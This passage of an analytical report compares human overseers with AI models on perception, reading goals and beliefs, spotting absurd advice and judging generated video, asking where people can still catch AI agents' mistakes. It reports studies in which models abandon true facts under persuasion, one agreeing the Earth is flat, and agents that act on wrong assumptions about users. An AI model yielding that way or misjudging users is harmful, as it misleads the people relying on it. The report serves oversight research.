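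The human advantage in following a rope past a crossing resembles infants' expectation that the visible ends of a half-hidden rod belong to one object. The connection is loose, because four-month-olds join the ends only when the rod moves, and these pictures are still. Adults have also had decades of practice with cables, roads and handwriting. It would be a mistake to attribute every human advantage in perception to core knowledge.

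### Rotation and counting compared with children

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, June 2026) compared models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. It used six tasks that psychologists had already validated with children, including vocabulary, mathematics and mental rotation. In the rotation task, the child sees a shape and picks which of two others is the same shape rotated rather than its mirror image.

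Every model was close to chance on rotation, including GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, and trying various prompts on smaller models did not help. Even the best models were also weak at completing a grid of patterns. In mathematics, children struggled most with multiplication and fractions, whereas the models struggled most with counting objects in a picture. Tan and colleagues shrank all images to 512 pixels on each side, which may have made counting harder for the models, given what *ResVision* found about small details.

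An overseer who can tell a shape from its mirror image could catch a part drawn the wrong way round in an assembly diagram. This lead may not last, because Tan and colleagues note that specialised vision networks can solve mental rotation, and an AI checker could use one as a tool. Within each task, how hard an item was for children was only weakly related to how hard it was for models. If that also holds for adults, people and models will make relatively few of the same mistakes on such tasks, so a person would be a useful second check even where a model is equally accurate.

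### Clocks and gauges

Reading an analog clock requires only telling the two hands apart, seeing where each points and combining the results. Alek Safar's ClockBench tests this with 180 specially made clocks in 36 designs, some with Roman numerals or unusual orientations. In September 2025, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, five people scored 89.1% and the best of 11 models scored 13.3%. Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL led a later leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, with 39.4%. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, part of the 2026 AI Index, reports scores of 50.6% for GPT-5.4 and about 90% for people.

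One cause of the errors is the gap between a pointer's tip and the scale. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, by synthsentience, describes tests in which models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reached the labels. Accuracy fell sharply when the tip stopped short, as an hour hand does, because the models had to extend the line outwards. Models could have the same problem with a pressure gauge or a compass.

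Models do worse when the scene moves. In April, Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues (*Lost in Motion*, 2026) showed models videos of circular, linear and Vernier gauges. They concluded that GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3 Pro and two faster models were not reliable enough for safety-critical monitoring.

Newer models probably read ordinary clocks better. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, a November paper on generating pictures of clocks, *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026)

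One paper uses GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 to read clocks, which makes sense only if they can usually tell the time. Hand-drawn clocks are still difficult for models. *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on scanned memory tests, shows a patient's drawing of 12:20 that a model read as 4:00 because it swapped the hands. The two hands were almost the same length, so a hurried person might have made the same mistake.

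### Which visual checks still need a person?

A model with tools can now do most checks of clean, computer-made images. Fable 5's 93.5% on CharXiv suggests it would find most errors in ordinary charts. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, a technical summary of the Kimi K3 model, lists Fable 5 at 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, where an agent has to operate real software. That takes planning as well as sight, so Fable 5 probably reads the screens correctly more often than it completes the tasks. An ordinary program can check whether two screenshots differ by comparing them pixel by pixel.

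People are still useful for tracing something through clutter, such as a cable behind other cables or a blood vessel in a scan. They are also useful for counting objects that overlap or blend into their background, spotting a changed shape in a photograph, and reading an unusual dial. They are less useful for finding two identical figures among many similar ones, since even careful adults got a fifth of those puzzles wrong in BabyVision.

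A person can sometimes check an agent's work instead of doing the whole task. An agent on ActiveVision took 12 to 15 minutes and cost $2.74 to $7.63 per item, and it often produced a picture with its route or count marked on it. A reviewer could see from that picture within seconds whether the line leaves the rope or cuts through a hedge. Nobody has yet measured how many errors people would catch this way, or how often they would accept a wrong route because it was neatly drawn.

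## Do people read goals and beliefs better than models?

An AI agent can read a screen perfectly and still misjudge the person it works for. It may book a trip the user had only asked about, or refer to a file the user has never opened. To catch such errors, an overseer relies on expectations about people's goals and beliefs, not about objects. People are far better than models at seeing goals in real scenes and in movement, but probably no longer better at answering questions about beliefs in short written stories. Models often fail to act on what someone else can see or knows, but human adults make the same kind of mistake.

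### The first tests with moving shapes

Adults who watch a few triangles and circles move around a screen readily describe one as chasing another. Infant researchers like such animations because the shapes have no faces or voices to reveal their goals. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turned them into a test for machines. In each episode, eight introductory videos show a shape moving around a grid, always consistent with one goal or habit. Two endings follow, one expected and one unexpected. A model passes if its largest prediction error on any frame is higher for the unexpected ending. That ending usually looks more like the introductory videos, so a model that has learned only the movements will fail.

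Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021) built a similar benchmark, *AGENT*, from 3D animations and checked it against adults' ratings. It covers preferences, efficient movement, hidden obstacles and trade-offs between effort and reward. They concluded that a model can reach human level only if it learns, or starts with, some representation of how agents plan.

*Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) used the Baby Intuitions Benchmark to test three small neural networks and, over Zoom, 58 infants aged 11 months. The networks had first trained on thousands of similar episodes, all with expected endings.

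| Task | Unexpected ending | Infants | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Two objects swap places, and the shape goes to the old place, not to its usual object | Looked longer | One predicted the old place, two had no preference |
| Multi-agent | The original shape, not a newcomer, picks a new object | No reliable difference | No difference |
| Inaccessible goal | The shape picks a new object although it could reach its usual one | No difference | One reacted, probably because it had learned that shapes go to reachable objects |
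| Efficient agent | The shape still takes a detour after the obstacle has gone | Looked longer | Reacted more strongly than infants |
| Inefficient agent | A shape that always took needless detours takes another | No reliable difference | No difference |
| Instrumental action | The shape fetches a key it no longer needs | No difference | Reacted, but only when the barrier was missing altogether |

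Infants showed the predicted surprise in only two of the six tasks. The result for efficient movement was clear (p = 0.008). The result for goals only just reached significance (p = 0.049), though a smaller first experiment had found both effects. When a shape had always moved inefficiently, infants' reactions did not differ reliably from no reaction. Stojnić and colleagues still credit infants with expecting efficiency from that shape, because the reactions also did not differ reliably from those in the efficient agent task. A hypothetical network that never showed surprise would have matched the infants more closely than any of the three real networks did.

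Even these small networks matched or beat infants on efficiency. In one version of that task, Gandhi and colleagues had found that all three were right on more than 99% of pairs. On preferences, the same networks scored 26%, 48% and 48%, while guessing would score 50%. The lowest-scoring network had learned to expect a shape to return to a place, the mistake the task was designed to expose. The other two mostly predicted that the shape would go to whichever object was closer. It is apparently much easier to learn to see that someone takes the shortest route than to see what they want.

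### Current models on goals and social scenes

*Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, March 2026) describes a harder test of the same kind. In its animations, two shapes of different strengths push objects around a walled space. Each shape has one of 36 possible goals, such as moving the blue object to the red corner, and the two are friendly, neutral or adversarial. On 100 test videos, people picked the right goal 78% of the time and the right relationship 89% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model and the only multimodal one in the study, did worse than people, and did particularly badly when the shapes competed for the same object.

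Competition is hard to recognise because two shapes in a tug of war stay attached to the same object and move together, much as they would if they were carrying it. A neural network trained on the animations got the relationship wrong in every competing scene. The paper's own program, SIMPLE, avoids this by working backwards from movement to goals, a method called inverse planning. It guesses each shape's goal, strength and attitude to the other, then simulates what the shapes would do if the guess were right. The better the simulation fits, the more probable the guess:

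P(guess | movement) ∝ P(guess) × exp(−β × total distance between simulated and observed positions)

The constant β sets how heavily a mismatch counts. SIMPLE then uses a stretch of the video where the simulation went wrong to revise the guess, and tries again. Two partners carrying an object to the same corner would not jerk it back and forth, so a guess of cooperation fits a tug of war poorly. SIMPLE did not differ significantly from people on relationships, or on goals in three of the four kinds of scene. In competing scenes, it found 59% of goals, while people found 76%.

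SIMPLE needs the exact position of everything in the scene, so it could not check ordinary video by itself. But a multimodal model can supply part of the input such a program needs. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash translated pictures of mazes and their written rules into code, and an inverse planner inferred what the characters wanted and believed. The combination came closer to human judgments than OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model, did alone. An AI checker could therefore use a tool to get some of this ability, at least in simple grid scenes.

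*Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) reports that newer models also read less into movement than adults do. Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, described short animations of two triangles. For clips in which one triangle coaxes, mocks or deceives the other, typical adults' descriptions average 4.3 out of 5 for how much intention they attribute and 1.7 out of 3 for how well they fit the story. The models averaged 2.3 and 0.9, and all nine scored below the adult average on both scales. When one triangle only chased or followed the other, the models' descriptions scored close to those of adults.

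The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. They saw each 20-second film as a grid of 16 stills, and other language models scored their descriptions, while human raters had scored the adults'. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from the format. But the models described the chases fairly well in the same format.

Real scenes show a larger gap. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) gives the full results for the benchmark that Elorian and Scale AI released in October. One question asks why a man in a video stops running after a bus. Viewers answer in their own words, and a model grades each answer against a list of required points. People scored 89.1% on the social questions, which cover motives, beliefs, roles and norms. The table shows the best models from four companies, and its last column averages each row's scores in the benchmark's other three categories.

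| | Social questions | Other categories |
|---|---|---|
| People | 89.1% | 93.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.1% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 43.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.8% | 48.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 25.8% | 41.2% |

Social questions were the hardest category for 21 of the 25 models. People also found them relatively hard, so GPT-6 Astra trails people by 43 points on social questions, only slightly more than the 41 points on physical and spatial ones. Guo and colleagues' choice of questions favours people. They kept 522 of 3,466 and dropped any on which reviewers did not agree unanimously. People often disagree about someone's motives in everyday scenes, so their lead over models there is probably smaller.

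This lead comes partly from people's better perception. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers, across all categories, by cause. They attribute 53% to misreading what was visible, such as a person's role or the direction they were facing, and 41% to failing to infer what was not visible. But better vision alone would not close the gap. *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (2026) used control questions to check whether models had recognised something a harder question depended on. Six of seven models got 70.5% to 86.0% of the controls right, 32.5 to 50.5 points more than on the harder questions.

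### Questions about what someone believes

Written false-belief tests avoid the problem of vision. In an invented variant of the moved-keys story, Maya puts a chocolate in the left tin and goes out, and her brother moves it to the right tin. When she comes back, she will look in the left tin.

If the tins are replaced with clear glass jars, Maya can see the chocolate in the right-hand jar as soon as she walks in, so she will look there. The two stories differ only in their containers. A model that has learned the rule "the person who was away looks in the old place" will get the first story right and the second wrong. This shortcut is easy to learn because psychologists have been publishing stories like the first one for decades.

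Researchers argued over this question in 2023 and 2024. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues review that work in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) and write that models often performed at or above human level when asked to interpret characters' mental states. Michal Kosinski's *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024) was a prominent early paper claiming that models had this ability. Tomer Ullman reported an opposing result in *Large language models fail on trivial alterations to theory-of-mind tasks* (2023). Natalie Shapira and others (2024) attributed much of the apparent success to shallow heuristics.

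Because models failed on the altered stories, their high scores on the standard ones were weak evidence that they understood belief. But the failures do not prove that they had no grasp of it, since a person reading quickly might also overlook the glass. The models in that dispute are several generations old, and a current one would probably get the jars right. An overseer is therefore unlikely to have much of an edge over an AI checker when a short text contains everything that matters.

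Models do worse when they have to work out who knows what from a scene or a long series of events. The nine models that described the triangles also looked at pictures of coloured blocks, some of them hidden from a person on the far side of the table. In 71.3% of cases, the models correctly listed the blocks that the person could see.

### Acting on what someone can see

The block pictures come from the Director Task, which psychologists use to test whether people act on another person's point of view. In one scene the model sees a small, a medium and a large block, and a partition hides the large one from the director across the table. When the director says to move the largest block, the director can only mean the medium one, because it is the larger of the two the director can see.

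Zhang and colleagues found that, without step-by-step reasoning, the models chose correctly only 12.0% of the time and moved the block the director could not see 77.8% of the time. Seven of the nine models got none of the 12 scenes right, and Gemini 3.0 Pro got all 12. In a control test, the block the director meant was also the one that stood out from the model's side. All seven models in that test got at least 11 of 12 right, so inability to follow the instruction does not explain the failures.

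The average rose to 59.3% when the researchers changed the prompt to ask each model to first list the blocks the director could see and then choose one. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 0 to 12 correct, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 0 to 10, and GPT-5.4 stayed at 0. Most of these models could evidently work out what the director saw but did not use it unless prompted to.

Adults have a milder form of the same problem. In published versions of the task, they are about 44 percentage points less accurate at choosing the right object than at saying what the director can see. The gap for the nine models was 59 points. In a version with real objects, adults reached for one the director couldn't see 24% of the time, and six-year-olds did so 52% of the time. These studies used somewhat different materials, so the figures are a rough guide. They suggest that people do better than the average model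 when the model answers without reasoning, but Gemini 3.0 Pro made fewer of these errors than adults usually do.

### Working with partners who know different things

In May, *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same ability in longer tasks. The benchmark has 300 tasks in a simulated house, most for a team of three agents running on the same model. Each agent has information the others lack, is barred from some rooms, and can send only a few messages. A typical goal is to open the fridge and put a certain object on a certain cabinet.

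The researchers describe who needs to know what with an operator K. If φ stands for "the bowl is on the table", then

K_B(φ) means that B knows the bowl is on the table, and K_A(K_B(φ)) means that A knows that B knows it.

B can learn φ only by seeing the bowl or getting a message. A task counts as done when the objects end up in the right state, whatever the agents know. Afterwards, each agent answers questions about what another agent knows, and the benchmark scores acting and answering separately. To ensure failures come from missing knowledge, Juneja and colleagues first ran every task with all secrets revealed and removed those that agents still couldn't complete.

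A coding agent generated the tasks, using earlier tasks as examples. Models had failed 80% of the examples used for the standard set and 90% of those used for the hard set. The table gives average success over three runs.

| Model | Standard: acted correctly | Standard: answered correctly | Hard: acted correctly | Hard: answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
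| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

No model completed any hard task in all three runs, yet on average the models answered 45.0% of the belief questions about those tasks correctly. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often say what their partners know but cannot reliably use that knowledge.

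The results on the standard tasks support this much less well. Both Gemini models acted correctly more often than they answered correctly, and only o3 and GPT-5.4-mini showed the opposite pattern. The models also answered far more questions correctly on the hard tasks than on the standard ones, so the questions in the two sets can't be equally difficult. The 0% is partly due to selection, since the hard set grew out of tasks that models had failed. Three successes in a row would also be rare at a success rate of around 5% per run. The percentages imply that each set of scores is based on about 40 tasks, although each task set contains 150. The results include no human scores, so they aren't direct evidence of a human edge.

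Juneja and colleagues read 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In one, a picture frame had to go on a particular kitchen cabinet, and only the first agent knew which one. It spent 15 turns on other jobs without telling anyone, so the second agent guessed and had the third put the frame on the wrong cabinet. By the time the first agent sent the right cabinet number, the third had no messages left and time was running out. In another, an agent opened a fridge and never told the teammate who needed to know.

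### Games where models match or beat people

Models do much better when they have to outguess only one opponent. In a study published in August 2026, Sohail and colleagues compared people with models from 2025 at two games. In the first, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer is a program that predicts how the player will react to its choices. GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 human players. Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 earned much less, but GPT-4.1 caught up with people when the prompt told it to predict the employer's choice first.

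The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs that reason to different depths, from one that does not model the player to one that predicts what the player expects it to do. GPT-5 adapted to each opponent and did better than the 184 people who played.

The conditions favoured the models. People had three or four seconds for each choice, while the models received the history of play as text and had no time limit. Higher earnings do not always reflect better insight into the opponent. The instruction to predict first also raised Gemini's earnings, although its predictions were worse than chance. Players who changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped Gemini partly by making it less repetitive. Even so, overseers have no obvious advantage in this kind of reasoning, and GPT-5 is no longer a recent model.

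### Noticing that a system has misread a user

None of these studies asked people to review a model's work for misjudgments about a user, so we have to infer any edge from how well people and models do the tasks themselves. The inference is strongest for tasks that involve reading goals or beliefs from someone's behaviour. If a household robot watches a person reach towards a shelf and hands over the wrong thing, a reviewer watching the recording will probably recognise the mistake, and an AI checker often won't. The difference between people and models on social scenes is more than 40 points, so reviewers could have a large edge even if everyday scenes are more ambiguous than those in the benchmark.

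The Director Task error has a close counterpart in office work. Suppose a user looks at a folder and tells an AI agent to delete the largest file, and the agent deletes a hidden file that the user can't see. A reviewer who reads only the log will find that the agent did what the user said, because the log does not show what was on the user's screen. The reviewer and the agent both need to know what the user could see. Given that information, a checker that lists what was visible to the user before judging the action might catch many of these errors without human help. The large gains from the two-step prompt suggest this, but a team would have to test its own model, since GPT-5.4 did not improve at all with it.

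It is harder to say whether people or models would better catch errors about who has been told what. A person who knew the first agent's secret would probably notice that it had told nobody about the cabinet. But tracking what each participant knows across several hundred messages is tedious, and people will miss things. A program can do part of this tracking. To check that its tasks are solvable, EnactToM already turns statements such as "A knows that B knows" into simple facts that change when an agent sees something or receives a message. A similar record for a real project could flag any instruction that relies on a fact its recipient never received, but it would not show whether the recipient had read or understood the messages it did receive.

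A reviewer who has read an agent's whole log knows more than the user does, and may not notice when the agent's summary refers to a decision the user never heard about. Adults make this kind of mistake on the Director Task, so the worry is realistic. Reading the summary before the log, with only the user's earlier messages at hand, should help, but this is untested.

Even attentive people are often unsure what a user wants. Individual viewers of the animations by Ying and colleagues misjudged more than a fifth of the goals. In a separate check on similar videos, a group's most common answer was right 97% of the time, so several reviewers may judge a goal much better than one. An overseer of an AI agent can usually do better than a vote by asking the user before the agent does anything that is hard to undo.

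## Which absurdities in text do people notice and models accept?

Overseers mostly check text, such as advice, plans, reports and logs. Physical and social expectations help them there only if they picture the events described. For example, a moving company's plan might send its only van to two addresses at nine o'clock. Advice might also defeat the asker's purpose even though every sentence is sensible. In early 2026, people were much better than most models at avoiding one mistake of that kind, though far from perfect.

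### Walk or drive?

In February 2026, a Mastodon user named Kévin told four AI assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk. But he should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

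A few days later, Felix Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* put the question to models available through Opper, a company that gives developers access to many AI models. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 of the 53 chose to drive. When each model was then run ten times, 106 of the 530 answers were right (20%). Five models were right every time, and 33 were never right.

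Nearly all the wrong answers cited the short distance, the fuel saved and the benefit to the environment. The reasoning behind some right answers was no better. Perplexity's Sonar model first chose to drive, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten repeat runs it made the same argument but chose to walk.

The survey company Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same two options, and 71.5% chose to drive. That is far above the average model but about the same as GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten. Some people probably pressed a button without reading, but many must have made the same mistake as the models, because careless answers alone would explain the result only if 57% of participants had pressed at random.

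These people answered the question themselves, whereas an overseer would read a model's answer. Seeing "walk" written down might make the mistake obvious, but a fluent argument for walking could also persuade people who would otherwise have chosen correctly.

### What happens when the catch is removed

A model can get the car wash question right just because it tends to answer "drive." To check whether it has taken the car into account, one can ask about going to the car wash to buy a gift card, in which case it makes sense to walk.

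Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, built 100 pairs of everyday questions on this principle. In each pair, one version has an unstated requirement that rules out the tempting option, and a small edit removes that requirement from the other. One edit changes a single word, replacing a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four of them agreed on the answer to each version and the edit reversed the answer. The table shows results for five of the ten models, in the versions available in July 2026.

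| | Takes the requirement into account when it applies | Acts as if it applies when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| People | 96% | 10% |

The two columns work like a hit rate and a false alarm rate, so the same conversion applies. If GPT-5.4 had the same 10% false alarm rate as people, it would take the requirement into account about 73% of the time, so people have an edge of roughly 23 percentage points over it. They have none over DeepSeek V4 Pro. The human figures somewhat overstate people's performance, because the same ratings were used to choose which pairs to keep.

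The models did worst on questions like the original, where an object has to be at the destination. The ten models together got 73% of these right, compared with at least 92% for every other type of requirement, such as a tool that can't do the job or a shop that doesn't offer the service. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose to drive only 46% of the time on average. The car wash question had been famous for months by then, but the models evidently still made this type of error.

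An experiment with seven open-weight models, whose internal probabilities anyone can inspect, gives some idea of why. Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly each model preferred to walk:

preference for walking = log(probability of "walk") − log(probability of "drive")

They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. The preference for walking to the car wash fell with distance along much the same curve as for coffee, but was lower throughout. Distance wouldn't have mattered if the models had treated the car's presence as decisive. Six models switched to driving to the car wash between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh chose to drive at 100 metres, but only because it had little preference for walking, even for coffee 10 metres away. These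 models seem to treat the need for a car as one more reason to drive, which they weigh against the distance.

### SimpleBench

SimpleBench tests the same weakness with a wider range of questions. It has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, covering space and time, social situations, and what its creators call trick questions. A typical question surrounds one everyday fact with details that suggest a calculation. In an invented example, Tom puts three scoops of ice cream in a bowl at noon, adds two more at one o'clock, and leaves the bowl in the July sun, and the question is how many scoops are in it at five o'clock. Adding them gives five, but the answer is zero because the ice cream has melted.

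SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports that people without specialist knowledge average 83.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, scored 41.7%. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4% on the SimpleBench leaderboard, and in June 2026 Mikhail Doroshenko's newsletter reported a new top score of 81.9% for Claude Fable 5. The latest scores come from *SimpleBench* (2026), a September 8 copy of the leaderboard that the browser company Tabbit could not later check against the original. It lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6%, GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6%.

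The human average comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each, so chance alone could move it by about five points in either direction. People therefore had no clear lead over Fable 5 in June, and Fable 5.1 has no clear lead over people now. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, the models also get a hint in the standard prompt, which describes them as always picking the most realistic answer and so steers them away from pure arithmetic.

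### Are these just trick questions?

One objection to all these tests is that they measure attention rather than knowledge. A trick question draws attention to the wrong detail, so a person or model that falls for it may still know that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

The objection is largely right about what models know. In one of Wunderlich's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash anyway, and then chose to walk. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly 100 times out of 100 when a short prompt laid out steps for reasoning. When two longer prompts written for a real product included the same steps, it was right 0 times out of 20 with one and 6 out of 20 with the other, though it almost certainly knew just as much about cars.

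*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, fuelling an electric car at a petrol station or paying with a photograph of banknotes. Each request includes numbers that make it look like an ordinary planning problem. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, pointing out the problem and declining 54.8% of the time, compared with 45.5% for GPT-5.5. The models did worse on requests that contained more numbers.

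Sometimes a model's output mentioned the problem and then provided a plan anyway. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked about the fact alone, without the task. Over 90% of the answers were correct, but the original outputs had already mentioned the problem, so they clearly showed some relevant knowledge. The researchers did not run this test on cases where the output never mentioned the problem, which were more common for some models. They also chose requests that made a strong model fail and tested no people, so these low scores aren't evidence that people do better.

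Suspicion may also help people on trick questions, as it would on any test that scores only hits, but it can't explain most of their success. A suspicious person would reject the tempting option in the edited versions of the paired questions too, and people did so only 10% of the time.

Greater caution could explain some of the improvement from better prompts, though. When Wu and colleagues told models to check first whether a task was feasible, the models declined far more requests. But every request in that test was impossible, so the models may just have become more cautious. Li and colleagues tried three reasoning prompts on four models, using paired questions. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly made a model better at telling the two versions apart, by about four points. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions mainly made it find requirements that weren't there.

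An AI checker can have the same problem. When Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers to the edited questions and told it about the requirement in each original version, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. Without that information, it made no mistakes in 480 gradings, but it had been given the correct answers, which a checker in ordinary use would not have.

Overseers need attention as well as knowledge. An overseer that knows where a car needs to be will still let bad advice through if it considers only the distance. The objection matters more for how long a human lead will last. If models already have the knowledge, developers may only need to get them to use it, which is probably easier than teaching them to see a hidden object.

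### Can a user talk a model out of what it knows?

A model may also state a fact correctly and then abandon it under pressure. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested this with five plain falsehoods: that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 5. They use "core beliefs" to mean convictions that much else depends on. These differ from core knowledge, and people can learn them at school.

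The conversations began with a model rejecting the falsehood. The researchers then appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a system trained on text can't really know anything, used the model's earlier concessions against it, or criticised its style of arguing. They offered no evidence for the falsehood. A model failed if it accepted the claim or suspended judgement on it.

All eight models from October 2025 gave in, usually within three to eight turns. Some of the eight from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted the appeals to friendship but eventually gave in to sceptical arguments. In one exchange, a DeepSeek model agreed to put its training aside and said the Earth is flat.

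The test is very easy to fail, since one lapse in five conversations is enough. If the conversations were independent, a model that gave way only 13% of the time would have an even chance of failing on a given claim. Sokol and colleagues do not report how often each model gave way, or how often it merely suspended judgement.

They did not test people either, but they predict that people would more often keep the belief while admitting that they couldn't answer the argument. That seems plausible for 2 + 2 = 4, but some people might concede a point about Spain just to end the conversation. A reviewer reading the transcript afterwards would not be under that pressure, and would presumably notice that the model had accepted a flat Earth. A second model might notice too, since every model rejected the claim at the start. It would be safer to show the second model only the final answer, because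 the arguments that swayed the first might sway it too.

### Which textual errors still favour people?

By November 2026, people had no general lead on simple written questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested 18 models on elementary tasks in text and images, written to be easy for people but hard for models. On the 315 candidate tasks, people were right 80.3% of the time. They scored lowest on mathematics (76%) and on reasoning and language (77%), and highest on vision (84%). Models did better on mathematics (98%) than on vision (83%), though on a smaller set of tasks. People found logical deduction hardest, but models almost always got it right.

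People also accept false premises. When one task asked about an event that never happened, three of the four raters named a real treaty. The models also accepted false premises, and they gave the textbook answer to riddles whose key detail had changed. These two kinds of error made up about 8% of their wrong answers and less than 1% of all their answers.

Even the best models still make some of these mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* has four versions of each task and counts a task as reliably solved only if a model gets every version right on four tries. In reasoning and language, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 88.9%, equivalent to 16 of 18 tasks. With so few tasks, these scores are weak evidence of how often such mistakes occur in practice.

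People probably still have an edge in catching advice that doesn't account for where something needs to be, especially when the text is full of numbers and the AI checker is a small or older model. Against the strongest current models, the edge, if any, is likely to be small, and nobody has measured it on errors like the car wash one. If the removal plan lists a time and place for each job, an ordinary program can find the clash. A person is more useful when the plan never mentions the van, because someone has to realise that both jobs need it.

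## Do these abilities help when people review real AI output?

Reviewers of real AI output don't know in advance how many faults a clip contains, if any. A generated video of a tennis match might show a stiff arm, an odd shadow and a player who walks through the net, and the reviewer has to decide which of these matter. So far, people judge the physics of such videos better than general-purpose models do. But on whether a robot finished its task, the best automatic judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another. Some of the expectations that help reviewers can also mislead them.

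### Rating the physics of generated video

*VideoPhy-2* (Bansal, Peng and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of clips of sports and everyday actions, such as juggling or swinging a sledgehammer, made by seven video generators. Three people scored the physics of each clip from 1 to 5 without seeing its prompt. They agreed 75% to 80% of the time, so real output is less clear-cut than the clips in most benchmarks.

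The physics scores from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model of the time, had a correlation of only 0.11 with people's scores, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A smaller model that the researchers trained on about 50,000 human judgments reached 0.37. Gemini did better on the narrower question of whether a clip followed a particular rule, such as that a ball should fall. It agreed with people 59% of the time, compared with 35% for random guessing. Its low correlation may therefore have come partly from failing to identify what to check.

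Later results point the same way. According to *PhysicsLENS* (2026), many of the ten open-weight models it tested were near chance when asked directly whether a video was physically plausible, and more specific questions helped eight of them. The best combination of model judgments and automatic measurements reached an AUC of 0.72 on 439 videos. AUC is the probability that a judge ranks a randomly chosen plausible video above a randomly chosen implausible one. If the scores follow two normal curves of equal spread, it converts into the sensitivity measure used earlier:

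d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

This gives a d′ of about 0.82. A judge at that level who wrongly flagged 10% of the plausible videos would catch about 32% of the implausible ones.

Even that may overstate how well the evaluator works. For videos that depend on properties nobody can see directly, a score based only on which generator made the video did as well as the full evaluator (AUC 0.72 against 0.71). Knowing which generators are worse helps when a collection mixes their videos, but not when a team's videos all come from one generator. Among videos from a single generator, the full evaluator's AUC was 0.67.

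Specially trained AI judges have improved. *RoboJudge* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.645 between its own trained model's ratings and human physics ratings of generated robot videos, though the material differs too much for a direct comparison with 0.37. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5.5 missed duplicated stickers and extra hands that most people would spot immediately. The paper chose this example to illustrate failure, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026), an automatic evaluator comparing pairs of videos agreed with people 5.4 percentage points less often than people agreed with one another. For a model that judged the videos directly, the gap was 12.9 points.

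### Real clips beside generated ones

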